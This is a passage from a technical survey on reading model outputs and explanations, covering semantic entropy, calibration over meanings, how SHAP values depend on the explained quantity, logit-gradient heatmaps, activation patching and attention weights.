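The comparison can still be useful when the total probability is low. In another test from *Scoring the Wrong Question*, models judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were right. "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million as the next token, but comparing their probabilities still gave an AUC of 0.86. An evaluator should therefore report the total probability of the permitted answers as a warning sign, and separately test whether the scores predict what they are supposed to.

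A high probability on the first token isn't evidence that the answer is correct either. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model gave its most probable opening token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. Forcing the model to start with other tokens barely changed the share of correct answers.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) prefers token probabilities to written answers because software may fail to find the choice in a written answer and random sampling can change the answer between runs. Both are advantages when a developer compares versions of a model during training. The paper also claims that scoring probabilities reduces the influence of the choices' order and phrasing, but Wang and colleagues found that, in five of their six models, written answers were more consistent when the choices were reordered.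 Written answers are better for predicting what a user will receive.

### Adding the strings that say the same thing

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the possible responses have these probabilities:

| String | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | 0.40 | Lyon |
| "Paris" | 0.35 | Paris |
| "It is Paris" | 0.25 | Paris |

The most probable string is "Lyon", but the most probable answer is Paris, with 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. In general, if φ is a function that assigns a meaning to each string, the probability of a meaning a is

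$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{s:\ \varphi(s) = a} p(s \mid x)$$

The method of Janeiro and colleagues would choose Lyon here, because it compares the most probable phrasing of each answer, and Lyon's has a probability of 0.40 while Paris's has 0.35. They prefer the maximum because they want to know whether a model has learned a fact in any wording. But a user who samples responses will receive Paris 60 percent of the time, and only adding the probabilities of all its phrasings gives that figure.

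A model can produce far too many strings to list, so researchers usually sample some. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used such samples to measure a model's uncertainty over meanings, which they call semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes their procedure. It samples several responses to one question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_k P(C_k) \log P(C_k)$$

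P(C_k) is the probability of group k. Some versions compute it by adding up the probabilities of the sampled strings in the group, while *HalluScan* (2026) uses the group's share of the samples. In the example, the entropy is 1.08 over the three strings but 0.67 over the two meanings. If all three strings had meant Paris, the entropy over strings would still be 1.08, but the semantic entropy would be zero. Entropy over strings therefore includes uncertainty about phrasing as well as uncertainty about the answer.

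To group the responses, another model judges whether one entails the other, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two responses belong together if each entails the other. The software compares each new response with a member of each existing group in turn and adds it to the first group where the two entail each other. If there is no such group, the response starts a new one.

These groupings can be wrong. "Paris" doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris" unless the judging model also receives the question. "France's largest city" refers to the same place as "Paris", but recognising this takes knowledge of France. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups responses by the similarity of their numerical representations of meaning, with a threshold of 0.75. This works across languages, but two long sentences that differ only in the name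 of a city might pass the threshold and be grouped together. Wagner and Abend ask where a response such as "probably heads" belongs, since it is neither the same as "heads" nor a different answer.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a person's. Three of the automatic methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match. Grouping mistakes can change the top answer. For example, separating "Paris" from "It is Paris" would put Lyon first again.

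Even a perfect grouping can't reveal an error that the model repeats. If every sampled answer is Lyon, the semantic entropy is zero, even when Lyon is wrong. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) accordingly describes the method as a way to detect confabulations, which are only one kind of false output, and notes that it takes a lot of computation. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adds that small changes to the model can change string probabilities a lot, so a single entropy value may be unreliable.

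### Calibration over meanings

Adding the probabilities of the strings that mean Paris gives that answer a probability of 0.60, but it doesn't show that such answers are right 60 percent of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They grouped a model's answers by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They called a model semantically calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of its answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct.

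They also offered a reason to expect this from next-token training. Suppose the largest group's answer is right only 60 percent of the time on questions where that group has a probability of 0.7. Scaling down the probabilities of all the strings in the group until they sum to 0.6, and scaling the others up to sum to 0.4, would lower the average cross-entropy loss by about 0.023 per question. Training should produce such an improvement if it is easy to learn. But the model produces one token at a time, so it would have to start adjusting probabilities at the first token. To do that, it needs information about its likely answers before it has produced any.

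Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated in this way exactly when no such improvement is possible, but they have only partly proved that training leaves no such improvement. Their theory predicts good calibration for base models, which have had only next-token training, when they answer directly. It does not predict good calibration after reinforcement learning or when a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

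The team ran more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and factual questions, with 50 sampled responses per question. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated and typically overconfident. In one family of Mistral models, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences.

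On mathematics problems, base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident. For example, if the right answer gets 70 of 100 samples on every problem, the most common answer is always right, but the confidence is only 0.7. The result for base models is encouraging, but few people use these models directly. It also depends on how the samples were grouped by answer, since for factual questions another language model had to extract the answers.

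### Which distribution the output estimates

Wagner and Abend think that much of the apparent overconfidence comes from comparing the wrong distributions. They distinguish three, which a biased coin illustrates. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time:

| Distribution | What it describes | Value for "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | How people continue this text | Depends on what people write about coins |
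| Response | The best guess about one toss | 1, because always guessing heads is right most often |
| Event | How the coin lands | 0.7 |

Preference training and prompts that ask for an answer favour the response distribution. On this view, calling such a model miscalibrated is a category error, because a value near 1 for "heads" is the intended result of training and not an estimate of the coin's bias.

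This explains why values should rise after preference training, but Nakkiran and colleagues' findings complicate it. Their base models also received questions with five worked examples, which should call for best guesses, yet the models' values still matched how often the answers were right. One possible explanation is that an ideal predictor of correct answers would put all its probability on the right one, while a base model with incomplete information spreads its probability over the candidates. The spread then reflects what the model failed to learn, rather than the randomness of a coin toss or how often people disagree.

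A user who reads a probability of 0.95 as the chance that an answer is right will make bad decisions if the model is right only 70 percent of the time at that value. This is true even if her reading is a category error, and whatever the developer intended the number to mean.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats a model's response probabilities as an indirect measurement of the probability of interest. The measurement set-up includes the instruction, the order and format of the evidence, and the permitted responses. This fits the idea of a contract, because an interpretation checked for one prompt may fail for another.

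### Token probability, agreement and stated confidence

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write a probability in its response. This is one of three ways users can get a number for the answer, and each has its own rule for what the number means.

| Output | Example | Plain reading | What the contract must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | "Lyon" has 0.40 | How likely the model is to produce this string | The prompt, the grouping of strings, and a check against correct answers |
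| Sampled agreement | 60 of 100 samples mean Paris | How often this procedure returns Paris | The sampling settings, the grouping, and a check against correct answers |
| Stated confidence | "Paris, 80 percent" | The response contains this number | What event the number refers to, and a check against correct answers |

How often sampled answers agree depends on the sampling temperature, which works as it does in temperature scaling. If "Paris" and "Lyon" were single tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would return "Paris" about 69 percent of the time. The samples would agree more often than at a temperature of 1, even though the model would contain no new information about France.

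Having a model state its confidence as a number avoids the conflict between guessing and estimating. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the model should answer "heads" when asked for its best guess and "70 percent" when asked for the probability of heads. Developers can also train stated confidence directly by scoring the number with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error.

But stated probabilities need not sum to one, and a number in a sentence is no more closely tied to the facts than any other text. Wagner and Abend cite Xiong and colleagues (2024), who found that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and Tian and colleagues (2023), who found them better calibrated than estimates from token probabilities. Both studies predate current models, so a user would need to test her own model to know whether either result holds for it.

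The number a model states also has token probabilities. If "80" has a probability of 0.5, "90" has 0.3 and "60" has 0.2, the most likely answer is 80 percent and the probability-weighted average is 79 percent. *Scoring the Wrong Question* used averages of this kind as forecasts, and they failed when the model was about to write a letter instead of a number.

Users often can't choose among token probabilities, repeated samples and stated numbers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* left GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 out of its comparison because their providers' interfaces didn't supply the necessary token probabilities. For such models, users can pay for repeated samples or ask the model to state a number. Either way, they have to collect correct answers to check the result against.

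## Why an explanation depends on how the output is read

A request to explain a prediction can leave open which number to explain. One run of a classifier yields logits, probabilities and a chosen class, and anyone who knows the correct label can also compute a loss. In the terms of Palacio and colleagues, each of these is a possible explanandum, or thing to be explained. The choice matters because an attribution, which gives each input feature a share in an output, can divide the credit differently for each of these numbers. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing explanation methods, lists the interpretation of outputs as a separate role from the interpretation of data and models.

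### Two features, three answers

Suppose a small model decides only whether a bird is a chicken. Feature a is how much of a red comb the photograph shows and b is how much of a pointed beak, both from 0 to 1. The log-odds of "chicken" are

$$z = -3 + 4a + 2b$$

A farmer wants to know what each feature contributed for a bird with a = 1 and b = 1, compared with a picture that shows neither.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the method switches the features one at a time from their comparison values to their actual ones and records how much each switch changes the output. It does this for every possible order and averages the changes for each feature. Two features have only two orders, so the four rows below contain everything the calculation needs.

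| a | b | Log-odds | Probability | "Chicken" at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.047 | No |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.269 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.953 | Yes |

If b changes first, the log-odds rise from −3 to −1. If it changes second, they rise from 1 to 3. Either way b adds 2 to a total rise of 6, which is 33 percent. For the probability, the average is

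$$\phi_b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.269 - 0.047) + (0.953 - 0.731)\right] = 0.222$$

The total rise is 0.905, so b now gets about 24 percent of the credit. In either order, b does not change the decision, so a gets all the credit for it.

| Explained quantity | Share of a | Share of b | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 67% | 33% | How much did the beak add to the model's score? |
| Probability | 76% | 24% | How many percentage points did the beak add? |
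| Decision at 0.5 | 100% | 0% | Did the beak change the answer? |

All three rows correctly describe the same model and the same bird. The last row also depends on the decision rule. At a threshold of 0.8, the app answers "chicken" only if it detects both the comb and the beak, so each feature gets half the credit.

Explaining the loss requires the label, because a feature that raises the probability of "chicken" improves the prediction for a photograph of a chicken and worsens it for a photograph of a duck. If the bird is a chicken, the loss falls from 3.05 to 0.05, and b accounts for 1.00 of that drop. If it is a duck, the features raise the loss by the same amounts. The share of b is a third in both cases only because the log-odds happen to run from −3 to 3.

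In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) studied the same three quantities for models with two independent, normally distributed features. They simulated a million cases for each of several settings. In one setting, the average log-odds were 0 and the two features' contributions had standard deviations of 2 and 1.

| Compared explanations | A feature's sign differs | The most important feature differs |
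|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| Probability and decision | 17.51% | 3.42% |
| Log-odds and decision | 21.63% | 6.95% |

Explanations of log-odds and probability can differ in sign for the same feature, even though higher log-odds always mean a higher probability. This happens because the comparison point is an average over the data, so learning a feature's value also removes uncertainty. Suppose the average log-odds are 1 and a feature has its average value. Learning this leaves the expected log-odds unchanged, so the feature gets zero in the log-odds explanation. But the sigmoid flattens towards 1, so unusually low log-odds reduce the probability by more than unusually high ones increase it. Removing some of the spread therefore raises the expected probability. With the same two standard deviations, the formula gives the first feature about 0.07. When the log-odds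 hardly vary, the sigmoid is almost a straight line over their range, so the two explanations nearly always agree.

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the quantity that the user acts on. A bank that accepts or refuses applications should explain the decision, and a bank that estimates its losses should explain the probability of default. This is sensible for the bank, but the decision changes abruptly at the threshold, so two almost identical applicants on either side of it can get very different Shapley values. An applicant who wants to know how close she came to the threshold would learn more from an explanation of the log-odds.

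### What the software explains by default

SHAP, a widely used library for computing Shapley values, lets the user choose which quantity to explain. Its explainer for models built from decision trees has a setting called model_output, which accepts "raw", "probability", "log_loss" or the name of one of the model's own prediction functions. The default, "raw", means different things depending on the model, such as log-odds for a two-class model from XGBoost, a popular library, and probabilities for a random forest from scikit-learn. A developer who compares the default explanations of these two models is therefore comparing shares of log-odds with shares of a probability.

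The documentation warns that the values may not add up to the number that the model's prediction function returns. In the example, the log-odds explanation has a starting value of −3 and contributions of 4 and 2. These sum to 3, and the sigmoid of 3 is the probability, 0.953. Applying the sigmoid to a single contribution does not give that feature's contribution to the probability. The sigmoid of 2 is 0.881, but b contributes 0.222 to the probability.

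A second explainer in SHAP works with any function and has a setting called link. With "identity", the default, it explains the function's output as it is. With "logit", it averages probabilities over the comparison data and then converts the averages to log-odds, which isn't the same as averaging log-odds. Suppose the comparison data are two photographs with log-odds of −1 and 3. The average of the log-odds is 1, but the average probability is 0.611, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.45. Two explanations in log-odds can therefore start from different values.

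### A function added to every logit

Many heatmaps use the gradient of a single logit, such as the logit for "chicken", instead of the gradient of the loss. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) showed that anyone who controls the model can change these gradients at will without changing the classifier's predictions.

Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the logits, so that amount can be any function g of the photograph x:

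$$\tilde{z}_k(x) = z_k(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } k$$

Every probability stays the same for every possible photograph, and so do the loss and its gradient. But the gradient of each logit becomes

$$\nabla \tilde{z}_k(x) = \nabla z_k(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

and the second term can be almost anything. If g is 100 times the brightness of the top left pixel, every class's heatmap will light up in that corner. If g is minus the chicken logit, the new chicken logit is 0 for every photograph, and its heatmap is blank. The app still prints "chicken: 65.9%" for the farmyard photograph.

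*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever class the classifier assigned, while heatmaps computed from the softmax values didn't change. Someone who wanted to hide a model's reliance on straw from an auditor could alter the model in the same way. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that such a difference can also arise without bad intent, since two training runs could produce models with the same outputs but very different logit gradients.

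This proves that the probabilities a classifier returns do not determine the gradient of a single logit. A heatmap of the "chicken" logit's gradient accurately describes how that logit changes with the pixels, but it isn't, by itself, evidence of why the classifier prefers "chicken" to "duck". The proof doesn't show that the heatmaps of ordinary networks are arbitrary, because ordinary training doesn't deliberately add a strange g. In practice these heatmaps often highlight the object in the picture, which Srinivas and Fleuret consider a puzzle.

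### Heatmaps as a picture of the data

They propose that a logit gradient may reflect what pictures of a class look like. The exponential of each logit can be read as an unnormalised probability of finding the picture and that class together. Dividing by the sum over the classes gives softmax, so this reading fits any softmax classifier. Under this reading, if all classes are equally common, the gradient of the chicken logit is also the gradient of log p(x | chicken). It points towards pictures more typical of chickens, according to a model of the data that nobody set out to train.

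Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea with 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100. They trained one network with an extra term that pulled this hidden model towards the actual distribution of pictures, another with a term that pushed it away, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. To check the hidden models, they changed random inputs step by step to raise a class's logit, then tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognise the results.

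| Network | Accuracy on test pictures | Generated pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Pulled towards the data | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Pushed away from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then used each network's gradients to find the least relevant pixels, replaced those pixels with the picture's average colour and measured how much accuracy remained. The second and fourth networks' gradients worked best, and the third's worked worst. The same was true when all four sets of gradients were used to find irrelevant pixels for the ordinary network, so the second and fourth networks' gradients worked better there than the ordinary network's own.

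The result fits the idea that good-looking heatmaps describe the data more than the particular classifier. It isn't conclusive, because the gradient penalty worked at least as well on the generated pictures, even though it isn't designed to match the data distribution. Smoother gradients could therefore explain part of the improvement. The paper also can't explain why ordinary training would align the hidden model with real pictures.

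The paper recommends avoiding tools based on logit gradients. For tests that delete pixels, it recommends measuring the change in probability or accuracy, because a change in one logit can again come from g.

### One class against another

Explaining a difference between two logits also removes g, which appears in both and cancels. The chicken logit minus the duck logit is the log ratio of their probabilities, so its gradient shows what favours chicken over duck. The gradient of a softmax value compares one class with all the others at once:

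$$\nabla p_k = p_k \Big( \nabla z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j \Big)$$

The term in brackets is the gradient of the class's own logit minus an average over all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose three pixels of the farmyard photograph affect the logits at these invented rates:

| Pixel | Chicken logit | Duck logit | Goose logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Comb | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
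| Neck | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

The heatmap then depends on the question:

| Pixel | Chicken logit | Chicken against duck | Chicken against goose | Chicken probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comb | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.34 |
| Neck | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.08 |

Straw raises the chicken, duck and goose logits equally, so it doesn't favour chicken, even though it looks like the main reason for the answer in a heatmap of the chicken logit. The neck matters only for ruling out a goose, so an explanation should include it when a farmer asks "why chicken and not goose?" but not when the farmer asks about ducks.

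Probabilities also have a drawback, because the heatmap of a very confident prediction is almost blank, however strongly the model responds to the comb. For two classes, the probability changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of the log-odds, and at p = 0.999 that factor is about 0.001. Differences between logits avoid this problem, but the user has to name the second class.

Srinivas and Fleuret show that gradients of the loss aren't completely reliable either. Adding a small, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), changes the loss by at most ε but can change its gradient with respect to each input number by up to mε, which is 10 when ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000. The gradient is vulnerable because it measures only the effect of tiny changes to the input. Covering the whole comb and comparing the loss before and after would give nearly the same result with or without the wave, because the wave can change the difference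 by at most 2ε.

### Covered pictures and unreliable probabilities

Methods that cover part of the input have a different problem, because they use the model's outputs on pictures unlike those in training. For example, the model's probabilities may not be calibrated on a farmyard photograph with a grey square over the bird's head.

Suppose the model gives "chicken" 0.97 for the full photograph and 0.95 with the beak covered, but only 70% of covered photographs given about 0.95 show chickens. The beak contributes 0.02 according to the raw outputs. If the second value were changed to 0.70 to match that frequency, the beak would contribute 0.27.

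Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, analysed this problem and proposed a correction called ReCalX. Their analysis starts with how useful a set of features S is to the model overall, measured by how much the average cross-entropy loss falls when the model receives those features and not just a fully covered input. They split this quantity into three parts:

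$$v(S) = \text{baseline bias} + I(S) - \mathrm{CE}(S)$$

The first part is the same for every S and measures how far the output for a fully covered input is from the overall class frequencies. I(S) is the information that the model's output contains about the correct class. CE(S) is the calibration error, measured by relative entropy, when the model receives only S. If the comb and the beak each yield 0.5 of information, but the calibration error is 0.01 for the comb and 0.40 for the beak, the comb seems to be worth 0.39 more.

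They also prove a bound for the explanation of a single input. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared difference between the explanation and the one from a perfectly calibrated model is at most

$$2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8 \log(1/\delta)}$$

The second term of the bound is about 4.9 at 95 percent confidence. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference cannot exceed 4. At that confidence level, the bound therefore guarantees nothing about these explanations, and the case for recalibrating has to come from experiments.

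ReCalX extends temperature scaling. It sorts covered inputs into groups by the share of features that are missing and fits a separate temperature for each group. To do this, the team took 200 validation examples from each dataset and made 10 covered versions of each example at every level, or 2,000 inputs per group. They measured the remaining error on at least 5,000 new examples. These are the largest errors at any level for ImageNet classifiers when black patches replaced parts of the picture:

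| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on complete images, made the ViT model's calibration worse. Calibration errors usually grew as more of the image was removed, but ResNet50's were largest when little was missing, so no single temperature would suit every level of removal. On tabular data, ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error by 6.9 to 92.3 percent.

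Decker and colleagues then tested the explanations. They ranked the features of several datasets by Shapley value, removed the top ones and retrained the model. On electricity price data, removing the top three features increased the loss by 33 percent with ReCalX's ranking and 24 percent with the original one. They also slightly altered 200 ImageNet pictures and measured how much the explanations changed. For DenseNet121, ReCalX reduced the average sensitivity of LIME from 1.17 to 0.95. LIME is a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs on partly covered pictures.

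These results are good evidence of which features contain information about the correct class, but weaker evidence of what the original model relies on. Retraining shows whether a new model performs worse without the features, and a stable explanation can be wrong every time. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), an earlier paper on ReCalX, evaluated heatmaps by how well they matched people's judgements and the location of the object. An accurate heatmap should fail that test if the model relies on straw.

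In the beak example, a developer who asks whether the deployed app needs the beak should use the raw 0.02, because covering the beak hardly changes what the app prints. Someone who asks how much the visible beak should affect her own belief needs something closer to 0.27. ReCalX never changes the predicted class for any given input, but using it means answering the second question instead of the first.

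### Measuring the effect of a component

The same choice arises when researchers study a model's inner workings. Activation patching looks for the parts of a model that produce an answer. The parts return numbers called activations, and the method copies some of these from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

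1. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the software saves its activations.
2. The model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the software records the output.
3. The model processes the second prompt again, but the software replaces one part's activations with the saved ones.

If the third run moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced part probably matters for recalling the city. How much it matters depends on the measure. One is the change in the probability of "Paris". Another is the change in the logit difference LD, the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

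$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{Colosseum}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{Eiffel}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

Suppose the difference is 4 in the first run and −4 in the second, and no other token has a noticeable probability. Dividing the change in probability by its own gap puts both measures on the same scale.

| Logit difference after patching | Effect by logit difference | Effect by probability |
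|---|---|---|
| −6 | −25% | −2% |
| −2 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% |

The first row shows a part that works against "Paris". It affects the logits as much as the part in the second row does, but the probability of "Paris" was already 0.018 and had little room to fall. Zhang and Nanda observed this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name. Earlier work had identified two components that lower the right name's logit. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names to create the second prompt, measuring probability revealed only one of these components, while measuring logit difference revealed both, which is partly why they recommend logit difference. However, each measure revealed only one of three components that copy the right name into the answer.

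*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the logit difference and the share of predictions that change from one name to the other. The two measures can give different results, as log-odds and decisions did for the chicken detector. For example, a patch that lowered the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.5 in every sentence would reduce it by 83 percent but change no predictions.

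A logit difference can also miss an effect. A patch that made the model answer "London" might leave the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" unchanged. A third measure, the relative entropy between the full output distributions, would detect the change, but it would also detect changes unrelated to cities. Reporting both the logit difference and the probability of the intended answer covers most of these cases.

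The results of activation patching also depend on the choice of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that make the answer a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country.

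The direction of copying also affects the result. Copying a part's activity from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether that part is sufficient to restore "Paris", and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary for keeping "Paris". If two parts must both work, as in an AND gate, restoring only one does nothing, but breaking either one loses the answer. If one of them is enough, as in an OR gate, restoring either one brings the answer back, but breaking only one does nothing. It is therefore hard to interpret a finding that a part had no effect without knowing the measure, the prompts and the direction of copying.

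### Reading inner layers as words

The logit lens applies a language model's output table to its inner layers. In a typical model, each layer adds something to a vector h, and only after the last layer does the model rescale this vector and multiply it by a matrix W to get the logits. The logit lens does this early, at layer ℓ:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

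A researcher might find that "Paris" is the most probable token from layer 15 of 24 onwards and conclude that the model has computed the answer by that layer.

This reading assumes that layer 15 encodes information the same way as the last layer. That may not hold, because training fits W only to the final vector. Suppose a model's vectors have two numbers, and W treats the first as support for "Paris" and the second as support for "Rome". If a middle layer stores them in the opposite order and a later layer swaps them back, the lens will output "Rome" at the middle layer when the vector there supports "Paris". This is like using the wrong label map, except that the error may differ from layer to layer. On some models, the lens returns implausible tokens for many layers.

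A successor, the tuned lens, trains a matrix and a constant vector for each layer to translate that layer's vector into one that predicts the model's final output. This can undo the swap. But the trained translation may rely on any information that helps predict the final output, including information that later layers never use. To learn whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to change the vector and see whether the answer changes, as in patching. Newer methods insert the vector into another prompt and have a language model describe it in words. These descriptions can express more than a list of tokens, but someone has to check whether they are true of the vector or merely plausible.

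### When two accounts of a mechanism are the same

Researchers who study the inner workings of a network often want to know both which parts are important and what procedure those parts carry out, but several procedures may fit one network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a proof by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that the match between procedures and sets of parts is many-to-many. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. On this principle, "AND, with high voltage as 1" and "OR, with high voltage as 0" count as the same interpretation because the same devices fit both.

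Nobody can list every model that fits an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence without naming the procedure. They make variants of a model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which should leave the procedure intact. They then check whether the inner vectors of a variant resemble those of its own original more than those of the second model. Resemblance here means that a linear transformation can turn one set of vectors into the other. The test runs in both directions, and if the original wins s times in n rounds of two comparisons, the score is

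$$1 - \left| \frac{s}{n} - 1 \right|$$

If the models share a procedure, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If the original always wins, s is 2n and the score is 0.

The score was first tested on networks whose procedures were known. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Six procedures were written, four that sort the numbers and two that count duplicates, and 100 networks were built for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so the procedures couldn't be distinguished by accuracy. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high, pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined sorting with counting averaged 0.01. The score thus seems to reflect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

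They then used the sentences about names to compare GPT-2 models with Pythia, a family of models in many sizes. Earlier studies had found a different mechanism in each family. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, a researcher could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the findings on this task to one with 2.8 billion.

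The evidence for that shortcut is weaker than for the hand-built networks. The "correct" answer comes from other researchers' analyses of the same models. Models within a family also share training data and design, which could itself make their vectors similar. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are unsure why. Even when a score is high, someone still has to work out what procedure the smaller model uses.

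## How people read outputs and explanations

If a heatmap of the farmyard photograph is red over the chicken's beak, a farmer could conclude that a small change to the beak would change the chicken score, that the beak raised the score compared with some other picture, that the app answered "chicken" because of the beak, or that the model knows what a chicken is. Any of these can be true while another is false, as the small model with a comb feature a and a beak feature b shows. Its log-odds are −3 + 4a + 2b, so a bird with both features gets a probability of 0.953.

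| Conclusion about the beak | How to check it | Result for the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: a slight change to it changes the probability | Change b slightly | The probability changes at a rate of 0.09 per unit of b |
| Contribution: it raised the probability compared with a picture without comb or beak | Compute the Shapley value | It added 0.222 |
| Cause: without it, the app would not have answered "chicken" | Set b to 0 | False at a threshold of 0.5, because the probability is still 0.731 |
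| Knowledge: the model knows what a chicken is | Test it on many other pictures | False, because a plastic hen with a comb and a beak also gets 0.953 |

A heatmap, like an output vector, needs a written explanation of what its values mean. This should include the colour scale, the output the colours explain, the image used for comparison, and the conclusions a reader may draw.

### What LIME, SHAP and MDNet allow a reader to conclude

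Palacio and colleagues use their questions about the what, the how and the why to compare three explanation methods, LIME, SHAP and MDNet. LIME and SHAP work with almost any model. MDNet is a network that diagnoses bladder cancer from medical images. It generates a written diagnosis and, for each word, a grid of attention weights over the image.

| | LIME | SHAP | MDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The model's input and prediction | The model's input and prediction | Activations inside the model |
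| Target | The weights of a linear model | The weights of a linear model | A 14 by 14 grid of weights per word |
| Method | Vary the input, run the model and fit a linear model to the results | The same, with constraints that leave only one solution | Train an attention module together with the rest of the network |
| Permitted reading | How much each feature influences predictions near this input | Roughly how much each feature contributes to the prediction on average | Roughly where the model's attention lay as it generated each word |
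| Causal reading | None | None | None |

Heatmaps from different explanation methods can look alike but support different conclusions. LIME's weights apply only near the input being explained. SHAP's values explain individual predictions, but they can also be combined over many inputs to describe the model as a whole.

Palacio and colleagues give two reasons for ruling out causal readings of LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs that may look nothing like real ones, and both replace the model with a simpler one that can't match it exactly. A bank could even exploit the artificial inputs by building a model that detects them and behaves fairly only on them, so that the explanation hides the model's use of an applicant's ethnicity. The team cites Slack and colleagues, who used purpose-built models to make both methods produce misleading explanations. For MDNet, the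 problem is that researchers dispute whether attention weights show what a model relies on.

It can be correct to say that a particular change to the input caused a change in the model's output. If a developer covers the beak and the chicken probability falls from 0.66 to 0.40, covering it caused the fall, because nothing else changed. LIME and SHAP summarise many such effects in one number per feature, and that number may not match the effect of any particular change. None of this supports a causal claim about the world, such as that having a beak makes a bird a chicken.

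### The dispute over attention weights

An attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each word of a text:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The weights α_i are positive and sum to one, and the later layers receive the average c. The name "attention" encourages people to read a large weight as a sign that the word mattered to the answer. Rizzo and colleagues point out that people tend to explain behaviour through everyday ideas such as beliefs and intentions, which can produce a plausible but unfaithful account of a model.

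In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, using a range of language tasks. They found that the weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. They then looked for other weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and found many, both by shuffling the original weights and by searching for weights as different from them as possible (*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, 2023).

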